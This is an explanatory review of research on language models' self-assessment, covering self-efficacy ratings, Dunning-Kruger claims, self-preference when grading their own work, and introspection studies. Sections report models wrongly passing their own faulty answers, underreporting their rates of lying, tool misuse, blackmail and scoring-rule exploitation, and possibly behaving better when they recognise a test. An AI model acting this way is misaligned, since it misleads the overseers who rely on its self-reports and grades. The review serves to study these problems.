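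Gemini's F1 never exceeded 0.07, so it held back only about 4% of its wrong answers. Yet its ratings before the task did help predict which questions it would fail, and they were more predictive when it considered effort or ability. The models in the contract experiment had mostly acted in line with their estimates, but they had to write down a probability and knew the penalty for a mistake. A developer who wants a model like Gemini to decline questions it is likely to fail would probably do better to set a cut-off on its ratings than to let the model decide.

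## How models rate their general ability and their rank

Developers often need to know more than a model's chance of solving one task. They may ask a model whether it is good at summarising medical notes, or whether it is better at this than competing models. The model must then answer without a particular task to inspect.

### Rating general skill

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do what a situation requires. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires such as the General Self-Efficacy Scale, which Jackson, Jensen and colleagues (2025) gave to ten language models in *Simulated Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. The scale has ten statements, such as "I can solve most problems if I invest the necessary effort". The model rates each from 1 (not at all true) to 4 (exactly true), so totals run from 10 to 40. The models completed the scale without any task, after three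 maths questions, after three common-sense questions, and after summarising three texts.

The ratings were stable. When the researchers gave the questionnaire three times, 380 of 400 ratings were the same each time, and reordering the statements changed the total in only one of 40 cases. But stable ratings can be unrelated to ability. All ten models answered every maths question correctly, yet their totals afterwards ranged from 18 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31 for Grok 4.

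This doesn't rule out a link with ability, because every model could solve the three questions, so they couldn't separate strong models from weak ones. Only the summaries varied in quality. Most of the mistakes in them concerned a medical note, but Grok 4 and GPT-4o also missed details in at least one other text. Grok 4 had the highest average rating, and GPT-4o's average was below the middle of the scale. With three summaries per model, the study could have detected only a very strong relationship.

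Some totals changed far more than any skill could have. Qwen3-30B gave itself the minimum of 10 without a task and 30 after the maths questions. The written reasons for high ratings used assertive, human-sounding language, while those for low ratings were cautious and avoided describing the model as a person. The total may therefore partly measure whether a model answers as if it were a person.

The models gave their lowest ratings to a statement about getting what they want when someone opposes them. Its total across all ten models was 11 or 12, where 10 is the minimum, while a statement about finding several solutions to a problem got 34 to 37. An assistant trained to be agreeable could reject the first statement for reasons unrelated to competence.

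The models' average total was between 22.9 and 24.6 in the four conditions, compared with 29.55 for human adults. The statements have no success rate attached, so a model with a low total is not necessarily modest and could still overestimate its chances on nearly every actual task. Mild pressure can also lower the ratings. Gemma 3 27B reduced its total from 21 to 10 after the researchers asked three times whether it was sure.

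### Rating skill from a task description

A rating should be more useful if it concerns a defined task. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, described 31 prediction tasks to four models and asked how well they would do. In each task, the model had to predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has diabetes, from one row of a table. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and from 0 to 1, and predicted their own AUROC. In the diabetes example, AUROC is the chance that the model assigns a higher risk to a random patient with diabetes than to a random patient without it.

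GPT-4o's ratings correlated somewhat with its results, while the ratings of the three smaller models showed no correlation with theirs. GPT-4o also performed best on the tasks, with an average AUROC of 0.77, against 0.66 to 0.72 for the others. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model needs some grasp of a task to predict how well it will do. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single strong model.

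The amount a model's risk estimates varied from row to row within a task predicted its success better than the ratings did. This variation explained about 60% of the variance in GPT-4o's AUROC and 27% in that of Llama 3.1 8B, probably because a model without any useful knowledge of a task gives nearly everyone the same risk. Measuring it requires no answer key, but the model has to make the predictions first, and models still predicted poorly on some tasks where their estimates varied widely.

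Ren and colleagues also show why a rating such as "good at medical data" can't be very accurate. They created more tasks by having the models predict other columns of the same tables. For GPT-4o mini, 81% of the variance in AUROC was between tasks within the same dataset and only 19% was between datasets, so success on one medical question was a poor guide to success on another.

Some columns are hard for any system to predict. To adjust for this, the researchers divided each AUROC by that of a conventional statistical model trained on the correct answers. The share of variance between datasets then rose to 53%. So GPT-4o mini has stronger and weaker subjects, but they only show clearly when it is compared with another system on the same tasks. A model that rates itself from a description has no such comparison.

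### Saying which tasks are feasible

Researchers can also ask a model where its abilities end. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur (2025) had five models write tasks they considered feasible for themselves and tasks they considered infeasible. Each infeasible task had to be infeasible for a particular reason, such as too much computation, missing context or a harmful purpose. Each model later received 400 tasks of each kind from its own list and either answered each task or declared it infeasible and gave a reason.

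The models' first and second verdicts agreed in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. According to the abstract, even the leading models are unsure of their capabilities "more than 80% of the time", which seems to reverse the figure. Some disagreements were overclaims, in which a model wrote a task as feasible and later declined it, and others were underclaims, in which a model wrote a task as infeasible and later answered it.

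All five models mostly overclaimed about the limits of their expertise and computing ability. When the problem was missing context, four of the five mostly underclaimed, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly overclaimed. Kale and Nadadur express this balance as

balance = (overclaiming rate − underclaiming rate) / the larger of the two rates.

The formula gives the direction of the errors but not how common they are. A model that never underclaims gets a balance of 1 whether it overclaims on 2% of tasks or 50%. GPT-4o had a balance of 1 for expertise and computing ability, although its verdicts there agreed 88% of the time.

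A bigger limitation is that nobody marked the answers. If a model says it can't do a task that lacks essential information, then answers anyway, the study counts this as underclaiming, even though the model was right at first and should have declined. Refusing a harmful task also reflects what a model is allowed to do more than what it can do. The results are good evidence that models are inconsistent about their own limits, but they don't establish that models underestimate what they can do, because that would require measuring their success.

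### Ranking against an expert and a layman

The models did not compare themselves with anyone in these ratings. Xu and colleagues came closer to a question about rank by having models play an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. They asked the model how many questions it could get right in sets of ten science questions, from high-school to doctoral level, but did not ask it for the answers.

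GPT-4o overestimated or underestimated itself depending on how it was asked. On 100 hard factual questions, its average confidence was 87% when it gave an answer and a confidence together, but it got 31% right. When it only estimated its score, its average confidence was 25% and its actual score was 36%.

Xu and colleagues report that all three models "overplaced" the expert and "underplaced" the layman. These terms are easy to misread because the paper's formula has the opposite sign to Moore and Healy's. Suppose a model expects to get seven questions right when answering as itself and five when answering as a random person, but gets six right both times. Moore and Healy would say it has overplaced itself by two. Xu and colleagues' formula gives −2, meaning the model has underplaced the other person.

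In Moore and Healy's terms, the models placed themselves too low relative to the expert and too high relative to the layman. GPT-4o and Llama 3 also placed themselves too high relative to the random person, while Claude 3 Sonnet's placement there was about right.

The formula can also count a sensible belief as an error, because the model itself plays the other person. For example, a model might expect a layman to get three of ten doctoral-level questions right, and real laymen might well do so. But if the model gets six right while playing the layman, the formula counts its prediction as three too low.

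### The Dunning-Kruger claim

In 1999, the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger reported that the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. Several researchers believe they have found this Dunning-Kruger effect in language models, although they don't all define it the same way.

In *The Confidence-Competence Gap in Large Language Models* (2023), Singh, Devkota and colleagues asked nine models 40 questions each and counted their confident mistakes. GPT-4 was highly confident about all 40 of its answers, but 15 were wrong. This is overconfidence, but counting confident mistakes can't test for the Dunning-Kruger effect, which is a claim about how weak performers differ from strong ones. The researchers warned against treating their results as definitive.

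*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports that models overestimate themselves more where they perform worse, both between models and between programming languages. Six models answered multiple-choice questions about 37 languages and stated their confidence in each answer. Weak models such as Mistral 7B overestimated themselves more than GPT-4o did, and the models were more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than about Python.

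In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) define the Dunning-Kruger effect differently, as a model being more overconfident on questions where it is less confident. They tested five models on newly generated yes-or-no questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

In the results for GPT-4o and o1, accuracy fell by about 25 points for every 10-point drop in confidence. A model that was 82% accurate when it claimed to be certain would be 57% accurate when it claimed 90% confidence, so its overconfidence would grow from 18 points to 33. When people answered the same kind of question, their overconfidence disappeared as they became less sure. They were right 81% of the time when they claimed certainty and 54% of the time when they said they were guessing.

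The two definitions can give opposite answers. The Dunning-Kruger effect in Sun and colleagues' data comes from the weak models under the first definition, since GPT-3.5 overestimated its accuracy by about 60 points and o1 by about 20. But the effect is stronger in GPT-4o and o1 than in the less advanced models under the second definition. That definition also implies that the people in the experiment did not show the effect, which is odd because psychologists discovered it in people.

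The steep fall in accuracy means that the models' confidence contained information about which answers were wrong, but varied too little. A confidence rating of 90% should have been closer to 57%. Stretching the scale could correct this, but only because confidence was related to accuracy.

### How the pattern can arise without self-knowledge

The first definition has a more basic problem. If four models score 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% on a test and all of them predict 70%, their predictions miss by +30, +15, 0 and −15 points. The weakest model overestimates itself the most and the strongest underestimates itself, as the Dunning-Kruger effect requires. But because all four predictions are the same, they show no self-knowledge, good or bad.

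The same happens if predictions follow ability too weakly. Write the prediction as a + b × score. The gap between prediction and score is then

gap = a − (1 − b) × score.

If a model's prediction rises by less than one point for each extra point it actually scores (b < 1), the gap between prediction and score shrinks as the score rises. This pattern therefore shows only that predictions vary less than scores do.

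Real models come close to the extreme case. Sun and colleagues found that their five models stated very similar confidence despite large differences in accuracy. In the terminal study by Suvarna and colleagues, always predicting 80% would have produced nearly the same overconfidence as the models' own estimates.

A second statistical effect, regression to the mean, can produce the pattern even when every prediction is correct. Suppose that 100 models would each get 70% of questions right in the long run, and that each predicts this correctly. On a test of 20 questions, their scores would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Models that scored 55% would look overconfident, and those that scored 85% would look underconfident. On a new test, each group would average about 70%.

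*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* acknowledges that the effect may be purely statistical. Confidence that varies too little is more likely than luck to be the main reason. Most of the languages had 1,000 questions, so luck would shift a score by only about 1.5 points, although it could shift the score for Ceylon, which had 90 questions, by about 5.

The study's correlations don't settle the matter because they use a second measure of confidence, in which the model repeatedly picks which of two questions it is more confident about. The researchers turn these choices into scores with a rating system like the one used for chess players, then rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. The scores rank a model's questions by confidence but don't show how many the model predicts it will get right. A model that predicts it will solve nearly every question can have the same average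 score as one that predicts it will solve very few.

In its correlation tables, the study defines overestimation as stated confidence minus this relative confidence, without using actual performance. The rank correlation between that difference and performance is +0.775, so the difference is larger for better performers, the opposite of the Dunning-Kruger pattern. The tables also give identical results for the 37 languages and the six models, including a probability of about 2 in 100 million that they arose by chance. At least the figures for the models must be a mistake, because six models can be ranked in only 720 ways, and even a perfect match could not be that improbable.

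### What would show a real effect

A weak model's overconfidence is a problem for its users whatever its cause. The claim that a lack of skill also makes a model worse at judging itself is disputed, and better tests of it are possible.

The effect of luck is easier to remove. Researchers can sort models into weak and strong by their scores on half of the questions, then measure overconfidence on the other half. A model that was just unlucky on the first half will no longer look overconfident on the second.

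This doesn't solve the problem of models that all give 70% as their confidence. Researchers should therefore measure discrimination instead of the gap, since a model's AUROC doesn't depend on its average confidence. If the effect is real, weak models will be worse at telling their own successes from their failures, on questions of comparable difficulty for each model. A training experiment, like the one the code study proposes, would provide even stronger evidence. If different ways of improving a model's skill all improved its self-judgment too, this would suggest that the two depend on each other.

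The evidence on discrimination is mixed. Ren and colleagues found that only their strongest model could anticipate which tasks would go well, which fits the claim of a general Dunning-Kruger effect. In Barkan and colleagues' programming experiments, discrimination improved with capability among the Claude models but not among the Llama or GPT models. A general effect should have appeared in all three families.

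### Grading one's own work

Models increasingly grade the output of other models, and sometimes their own. When a model grades its own output, the grade is a self-rating of one piece of work. If it grades itself more generously than it grades others, the extra generosity is the bonus c that made ability impossible to infer even with anchor tasks. The bonus can be measured with an answer key.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, did this for 12 models. Each model judged whether an answer met specific criteria, such as containing no commas or passing a certain software test. A program could check the truth. The researchers looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met:

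self-preference ratio = error rate on the judge's own answers / average error rate on answers from unrelated models

A judge that wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. The ratio is 1 if the judge wrongly passes both at the same rate.

On simple writing instructions, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two differed from 1 by a statistically significant margin. The ratios were larger on programming tests, at about 1.7 to 1.8 for both Claude models and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A judge that rarely makes mistakes about other models' answers can have a very high ratio, so GPT-5's ratio of 20 does not mean that it passed most of its own failures.

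One possible explanation is that strong models make subtler mistakes, which any judge would find hard to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared answers within four groups of similar difficulty, measured by how often all 12 judges judged them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three groups, but zero in the easiest.

This makes general difficulty an unlikely explanation, but the bias may not be favouritism either. A model that misunderstands a programming problem may write a faulty solution and then overlook the fault for the same reason, which is just as bad for someone who relies on the grade. Averaging difficulty over 12 judges does not control for a misunderstanding that only one of them has.

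HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. No program can check medical advice, so the researchers used the majority vote of five models from different developers as the reference. After subtracting each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4.6 points on a 100-point scale and the small Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, while Gemma 3 12B underrated itself by 2.1. So self-preference is common but not universal, and a fixed deduction from every self-grade would make some grades less accurate.

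Taking the majority verdict of several models reduced self-preference but did not remove it. The bias was much stronger when a judge had to choose the better of two answers than when it checked one answer against a list of criteria.

### When the comparison group changes the sign

The HealthBench figures depend on which models supplied the reference, and a study from the payments industry shows how much this can matter. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had five models explain which kinds of merchant are risky for a payment network and why. Each model then scored all five explanations, including its own, from 0 to 10 for qualities such as accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged the scores over ten rounds. Twenty-six payments experts also scored the explanations without knowing which model had written them.

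The table shows the scores from rounds in which the models were told who had written what. The peer averages are calculated from the published self-scores and differences.

| Model | Own score | Average of four peers | Average of experts | Own minus peers | Own minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 8.57 | 8.20 | +0.77 | +1.14 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 8.37 | 8.05 | +0.71 | +1.03 |
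| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 9.08 | 9.39 | 8.88 | −0.31 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 9.13 | 8.81 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 8.31 | 7.73 | +0.21 | +0.79 |

Claude's self-scores were too low compared with the other models' scores, but slightly too high compared with the experts'. GPT-5.1's self-scores also looked low next to the other models' scores, but they matched the experts' almost exactly. The self-scores are the same in both comparisons. The results differ because the models on average scored the explanations 0.46 points higher than the experts did.

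Peer scores alone could not have revealed this shared leniency. If all five models add half a point to every score, none deviates from the others as a result. Wang and colleagues prove that the deviations from peers for any one explanation add up to zero, so if some models look generous, others must look harsh.

The change of sign for Claude is less certain than it appears in the table. The experts' scores for Claude had a standard deviation of 0.76, so the average of 26 experts has a standard error of about 0.15, and a difference of 0.20 could easily be chance. The differences for Gemini and Grok are more than a point and are unlikely to be chance. Hiding the authors' names made the models' deviations from their peers about a quarter smaller on average but reversed none of them, so knowing whose work it was explains only a small part of the bias.

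The self-scores were a particularly poor guide to rank. Gemini had the highest self-score, but the experts ranked it third. The peer averages were too high for every model, but they gave the same order as the experts' ranking. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because there were only five models, with one set of explanations each.

Wang and colleagues also used four years of payment records to check whether the merchants each model had called risky did have more fraud, disputed payments and refunds. Claude again came first, with a rank correlation of 0.77, but Gemini was second with 0.69 and GPT-5.1 only fourth with 0.56. Each model had named just 15 kinds of merchant, so the lower places could easily change with more data. The records are also a narrower test than the experts' judgments, because they show whether a merchant is risky but not whether the explanation is clear or complete.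 GPT-5.1 could be second best at explaining risk but fourth best at recognising it, in which case a claim to be "better than most models at merchant risk" would be true only of its explanations.

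## Whether a model's self-report is about that model

A model's self-assessment can be correct without being based on information about that model. For example, a model's warning that it is bad at multiplying long numbers may well be correct, but the same warning applies to most other language models, and the model could have learned it from an article about chatbots.

In the terminal study by Suvarna and colleagues, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B gave the same estimate for the authentication task, although only GLM-5.2 ever solved it. Anyone who had read the task could have come up with that number. On another task, the models' estimates were far apart and roughly matched their results, so those estimates distinguished the two models. Two tasks are weak evidence, so a proper test has to make this comparison many times.

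### What a self-report has to beat

A self-report shows self-knowledge only if it predicts the model's results better than sources with no information specific to that model. The easiest such source to obtain is the answer to a generic-subject question, which asks about "capable AI agents in general" instead of "you". If both answers predict the model's results equally well, asking about "you" has added nothing. Other models' self-reports are a second source, and if the model has self-knowledge, its own self-report should predict its results better than theirs do. A third is the cross-model mean, which averages other models' measured results.

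The cross-model mean is a demanding rival, because a model that answers a question about itself usually has no measurements to consult. A self-report can predict less well than the mean and still contain something that the mean lacks. A partial correlation checks for this by removing whatever the mean already explains:

partial correlation = (r_sb − r_sm × r_mb) / √((1 − r_sm²)(1 − r_mb²)),

where s is the self-report, b the model's behaviour and m the cross-model mean. Suppose the self-report correlates with behaviour at 0.4 and the mean does so at 0.8. If the self-report and the mean correlate with each other at 0.5, the partial correlation is zero, so the self-report only repeats part of what the mean contains. If they correlate at 0.2, it is 0.41, and the self-report adds something of its own.

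### Nine evaluations and twelve models

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) applied all of these comparisons using nine evaluations. Most concern conduct more than ability: discrimination in decisions about people, giving in to a user who is wrong, exploiting a faulty scoring rule, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, breaking company policy, handing customers over to a human, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The ninth, Capability, measures accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

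Each evaluation measures a rate under several conditions. In the test of giving in, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user objects. Blandfort and Pawar had the models predict these rates and scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates, so a model did well if it predicted higher rates for the conditions where its measured rates were higher. A model that predicted the same rate for every condition scored zero, as Llama 3.3 70B did in the test of giving in, where it predicted 0% for every subject.

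The 12 entries were six small or medium-sized models, entered once each, and three larger ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, entered both with and without reasoning. Blandfort and Pawar compared 15 prediction methods. They chose the methods' settings on one part of the data and wrote down 13 expected outcomes before scoring the methods on the rest. Nine of the expected outcomes occurred, one partly occurred, and three did not. The table shows the average correlations for the main methods.

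| Prediction method | All nine evaluations | Capability only |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report from a description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Generic-subject question from a description | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Self-prediction with the exact test items | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Generic-subject question with the exact items | +0.28 | +0.40 |
| Other models' self-predictions with the exact items | +0.35 | +0.62 |
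| Cross-model mean of measured behaviour | +0.53 | +0.83 |

Seeing the exact test items made the models' predictions much better, but asking about "you" instead of a generic subject did not. When the models saw the items, they predicted a generic subject's results at least as well as their own, and the difference of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

The result of +0.35 for other models' answers is not quite fair evidence against self-knowledge, because it averages the answers of about ten models, which cancels out some of their individual errors, while a self-prediction comes from a single model. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also scored each model's answers against every model's behaviour, one at a time. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with that of the other models. Even without averaging, then, the advantage of self-prediction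 was very small, at 0.02.

The near-zero result for self-reports from a description is weaker evidence about self-knowledge, because a short description may not determine what happens on the test. Blandfort and Pawar also had a separate model write new scenarios from the same descriptions, and the tested models' behaviour in these scenarios correlated with their original rates at 0.14. A model that predicted its behaviour in the described situation perfectly could therefore still have predicted its benchmark results poorly. Self-prediction with the exact items avoids this problem on the five evaluations without long interactions, and is the better test.

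The study did not detect an advantage for larger models. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports had an average correlation 0.02 higher than those of the smaller models, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Removing "you" from the question did not worsen the larger models' results either.

### Why Capability leaves little to know

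For someone interested in ability, the Capability column is the relevant one, and it needs a different reading from the rest. Models largely agree on which exam subjects are hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the variation between conditions is specific to one model as

model-specific share = 1 − (r_pool / c)²,

where r_pool is the correlation between the model's rates and the cross-model mean, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach, given the noise in the measurements. There is a fair amount of noise, because each subject has only 20 questions. A model with a true accuracy of 80% in a subject will typically measure about 9 points too high or too low. If c is 0.85, a correlation of 0.83 leaves a share of about 0.05. Blandfort and Pawar's own estimate for Capability is 0.04.

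So little was specific to any one model that even perfect self-knowledge could hardly have improved on the cross-model mean. The near tie between self-prediction (+0.43) and the generic-subject question (+0.40) is therefore weak evidence that models lack self-knowledge of their abilities. The gap between both scores and +0.83 is more informative. It shows that the models did not know which subjects are hard for language models in general. The task also requires a model to judge whether its answer is correct, not just to predict that answer.

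The small model-specific share describes only the pattern across subjects. If one model scores 20 points higher than another in every subject, their results correlate perfectly, and the model-specific share is zero even though one model is much better. A model's self-ratings might therefore reflect its overall level accurately without this measure showing it.

The airline test, in which an agent handles customers who demand things that company policy forbids, is at the other extreme. About 97% of the reliable variation is specific to the model, so the cross-model mean is useless as a predictor (−0.09). Self-prediction with the exact items reached +0.11, against −0.09 for the generic-subject question, but this difference is weak evidence of self-knowledge because each model had only seven conditions. Correlations from so few points vary so much that even an average over eleven models has a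 standard error of at least 0.12. The models also saw only the start of each conversation, which made the rest hard to predict.

The study's best evidence of self-knowledge is a partial correlation of 0.12 between models' behaviour and their self-predictions with the exact items, after removing the cross-model mean. Direct self-reports added nothing reliable after the same adjustment. The effect came mainly from the tests of discrimination and of giving in to users. The correlation may not reflect self-knowledge, because a model that reads the items carefully could notice something that the average of the other models misses, which would help it predict any model's behaviour.

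### The first-person bias

Asking about "you" did change the level of the answers, usually in the model's favor. The next table covers questions asked from a description only. Errors are the average prediction minus the measured rate, in percentage points, so a negative number means the prediction was too low. Some differences are off by one because of rounding.

| Evaluation | Error when asked about "you" | Error when asked about AI agents | Difference |
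|---|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a wrong user | −8 | +5 | −13 |
| Exploiting a scoring rule | −2 | +31 | −32 |
| Breaking company policy | −12 | −5 | −6 |
| Misusing tools under pressure | −42 | −35 | −6 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 | −14 |
| Blackmail and similar acts | −33 | −17 | −17 |
| Capability (accuracy) | −8 | −15 | +7 |

On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the first-person wording lowered predictions by an average of 15 points without the exact items in view and 9 points with them. On Capability, where a high rate reflects well on the model, it raised predictions by 7 points without the items and 2 points with them. A general bias toward low numbers would not explain that increase. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is exploratory.

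The generic-subject question, recommended as the less biased one, is less biased on average because its too-high and too-low predictions cancel out more. Its typical prediction is no closer to the truth. In the test of exploiting a scoring rule, the first-person answers were nearly right and the generic ones were 31 points too high. On Capability, the flattering shift brought the estimate closer to the truth. Across all nine evaluations, the average absolute error was 25 points for self-reports and 27 for the generic question.

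The wording of the question may change the kind of answer a model gives. A model often states a rule when asked what it would do, such as "I would not", and puts the rate at exactly zero, but it more often estimates a frequency when asked about AI agents in general. In a follow-up experiment that changed only the subject of the question, 72% of the answers about the model itself were exactly zero, compared with 49% of the answers about AI agents in general.

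### Training a model to describe itself

Finetuning, or further training on selected examples, might give a model the self-knowledge it lacks. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on records of their own behaviour. A typical example contained several questions of one kind, a request to estimate how many out of 100 such questions the model would answer with "yes", and the measured number. The researchers then tested whether each model could predict its bias towards "yes", which is how much more often it agrees with a statement when agreeing means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no".

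All four models became better at this, but the training also changed their bias. Qwen2.5-72B's new predictions correlated at 0.95 with its behaviour before the training and at 0.85 with its behaviour afterwards, so they fitted the old model better than the new one. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama 3.3 70B, whose behaviour changed most, but the published correlations for that model contradict this, at 0.74 with its old behaviour and 0.93 with its new behaviour.

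Training can also make models more typical, which makes it look more successful than it is. In the discrimination test, all four models' self-reports improved, but three of the models had also become more typical, so the cross-model mean predicted them better as well. After subtracting the change in how well the mean predicted the models, gains of 0.07 to 0.29 remained. The models showed no consistent gains on Capability or in the test of giving in. Anyone who trains a model to describe itself therefore needs to measure its behaviour again afterwards, and to include kinds of questions that weren't used in training.

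### Ignorance or misreporting

A model can give the same answers whether it is hiding its behaviour or has no accurate information about it. Blandfort and Pawar tried to distinguish these cases with a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The model gives only the number of behaviours on a list that it would show, not which ones. Comparing its counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimated rate for that behaviour without the model having to admit to it. These estimates had a correlation of zero with actual behaviour.

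When Blandfort and Pawar asked about tool misuse in slang and added that models do it all the time, Llama 4 Maverick stopped denying that it would misuse tools, and its answers correlated with its behaviour at 0.47. The same prompt did not work on other models. Self-reports may therefore fail partly because models suppress what they know, and Blandfort and Pawar accept that their experiments cannot fully tell ignorance from deliberate misreporting. Capability would be the natural place to look for pure ignorance, since a model has little reason to misreport its history marks, but it is also the area where a model has the least to know about itself.

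The study reports other limits. The evaluations are public, the models reasoned only briefly or not at all, and the estimates of what is model-specific depend on which models are in the pool. Some of the larger models never misbehaved in certain tests, which left no variation to predict. They may have behaved well because they recognised that they were being tested, in which case their measured rates would be the wrong rates to predict.

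### The case for privileged access

The best-known evidence on the other side concerns privileged access, a model's ability to use information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts, without letting them write out the response first. A model might have to say what the second character of its response would be, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options.

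The researchers finetuned one model on examples of its own behaviour and a second model on the same kind and number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then predicted how the first model would respond to new types of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. When GPT-4o was the model being predicted, it was correct 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the difference. With more training examples, GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%.

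In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

Binder and colleagues also report limits to this advantage. Before the training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Even the trained models could not predict features of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story. GPT-4o was also slightly better (76.5%) than Llama itself (74.5%) at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" This test is similar to Blandfort and Pawar's test of giving in, and the two studies agree on this point.

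Critics dispute what the advantage means. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues argue that models generally predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model is most similar to itself. They found no extra advantage beyond this similarity. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that a model may just compute its response internally and read off the second character, without representing anything about its own states. That matters for claims about introspection but less for someone who wants an accurate forecast, because a forecast made by simulation is still about the right model. The similarity argument matters more in practice, because it implies that a closely related model might give an equally good forecast.

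Later studies disagree too. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two 8-billion-parameter models to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own or the other model's behaviour, and the outsider did as well as the model itself. Two further studies found an advantage:

- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour more than explanations by outside models do, even when the outside models are stronger.
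- Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found that models without special training predicted features of their own output, such as its fifth word, better than other models did on average.

Neither result rules out the similarity explanation. Some apparent self-knowledge can also be matched by another model with the same evidence. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model writes a sentence and judges its own temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Another model that reads the same prompt and sentence makes the same judgement. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) summarises the experiment as finding that the model that wrote the sentence was no more accurate than the other model.

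### The Delegate Game

A model may also have a useful signal of its own confidence but fail to put it into words. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested for such a signal without asking models to report their confidence. His Delegate Game is based on experiments on animals, which cannot say how sure they are but can decline a hard trial. Ackerman first tested which questions the model could answer by itself. In the game, the model sees how a teammate did on similar questions. It then either answers each question or passes it to the teammate, trying to get the team as many right answers as possible.

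A model that can use its own confidence should keep the questions it can answer and pass on the others. But it could also make these choices based on how hard a question looks, so Ackerman controlled for subject, length, human difficulty ratings and similar cues. For models whose token probabilities are available, he also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

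Many of the 17 models still passed more often on questions they had earlier got wrong, but the effect was weak. The partial correlation between earlier correctness and the decision to pass was at most 0.3. The decisions correlated more strongly with the models' earlier uncertainty, which Ackerman measured by how evenly a model had spread its probability over the answer options. That partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Newer models generally did better than older ones.

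The models also relied on misleading cues. Several handed off more of the questions that called for a number, although they were better than average at those. OpenAI's models tended to answer too many questions themselves, perhaps because of how the company trained them. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet led its team to a higher score than the stronger of the two players would have achieved alone. The margin was 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

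The game is good evidence that some models use an internal signal of uncertainty. It is less clear whether the signal is specific to the model, because Ackerman controlled for what makes questions hard for people but not for what makes them hard for language models in general. If most models are unsure about the same obscure questions, any of their uncertainty signals would partly predict the tested model's decisions. Controlling for other models' results on each question would show how much the tested model's own signal still adds to the prediction.

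Ackerman's Second Chance Game comes closer to Binder and colleagues' question. A model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and must choose a different one without seeing the original, so it has to work out what it would have said. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed their answers more often than after a neutral request to answer again. Random guessing, choosing implausible options or added noise could not explain the difference. But even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have, so this ability is limited too.

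### One response or many situations

The two lines of evidence partly concern different things. Binder and colleagues asked about one response to one prompt, while most of Blandfort and Pawar's questions concerned a rate over many situations. A model that reads a prompt already computes the beginning of its response, so training may only have to connect this computation to the self-report. But when it reads a question, it does not compute how often it would give in across a whole exam subject, so it would have to learn that rate as a separate fact.

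Blandfort and Pawar propose this explanation as a hypothesis, and one of their experiments supports it. They repeated Binder and colleagues' training with 30,000 examples. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy in predicting single responses rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation for its self-reported rates barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. The same happened with three other models. Accuracy in predicting single responses is therefore poor evidence that a model can describe its general tendencies.

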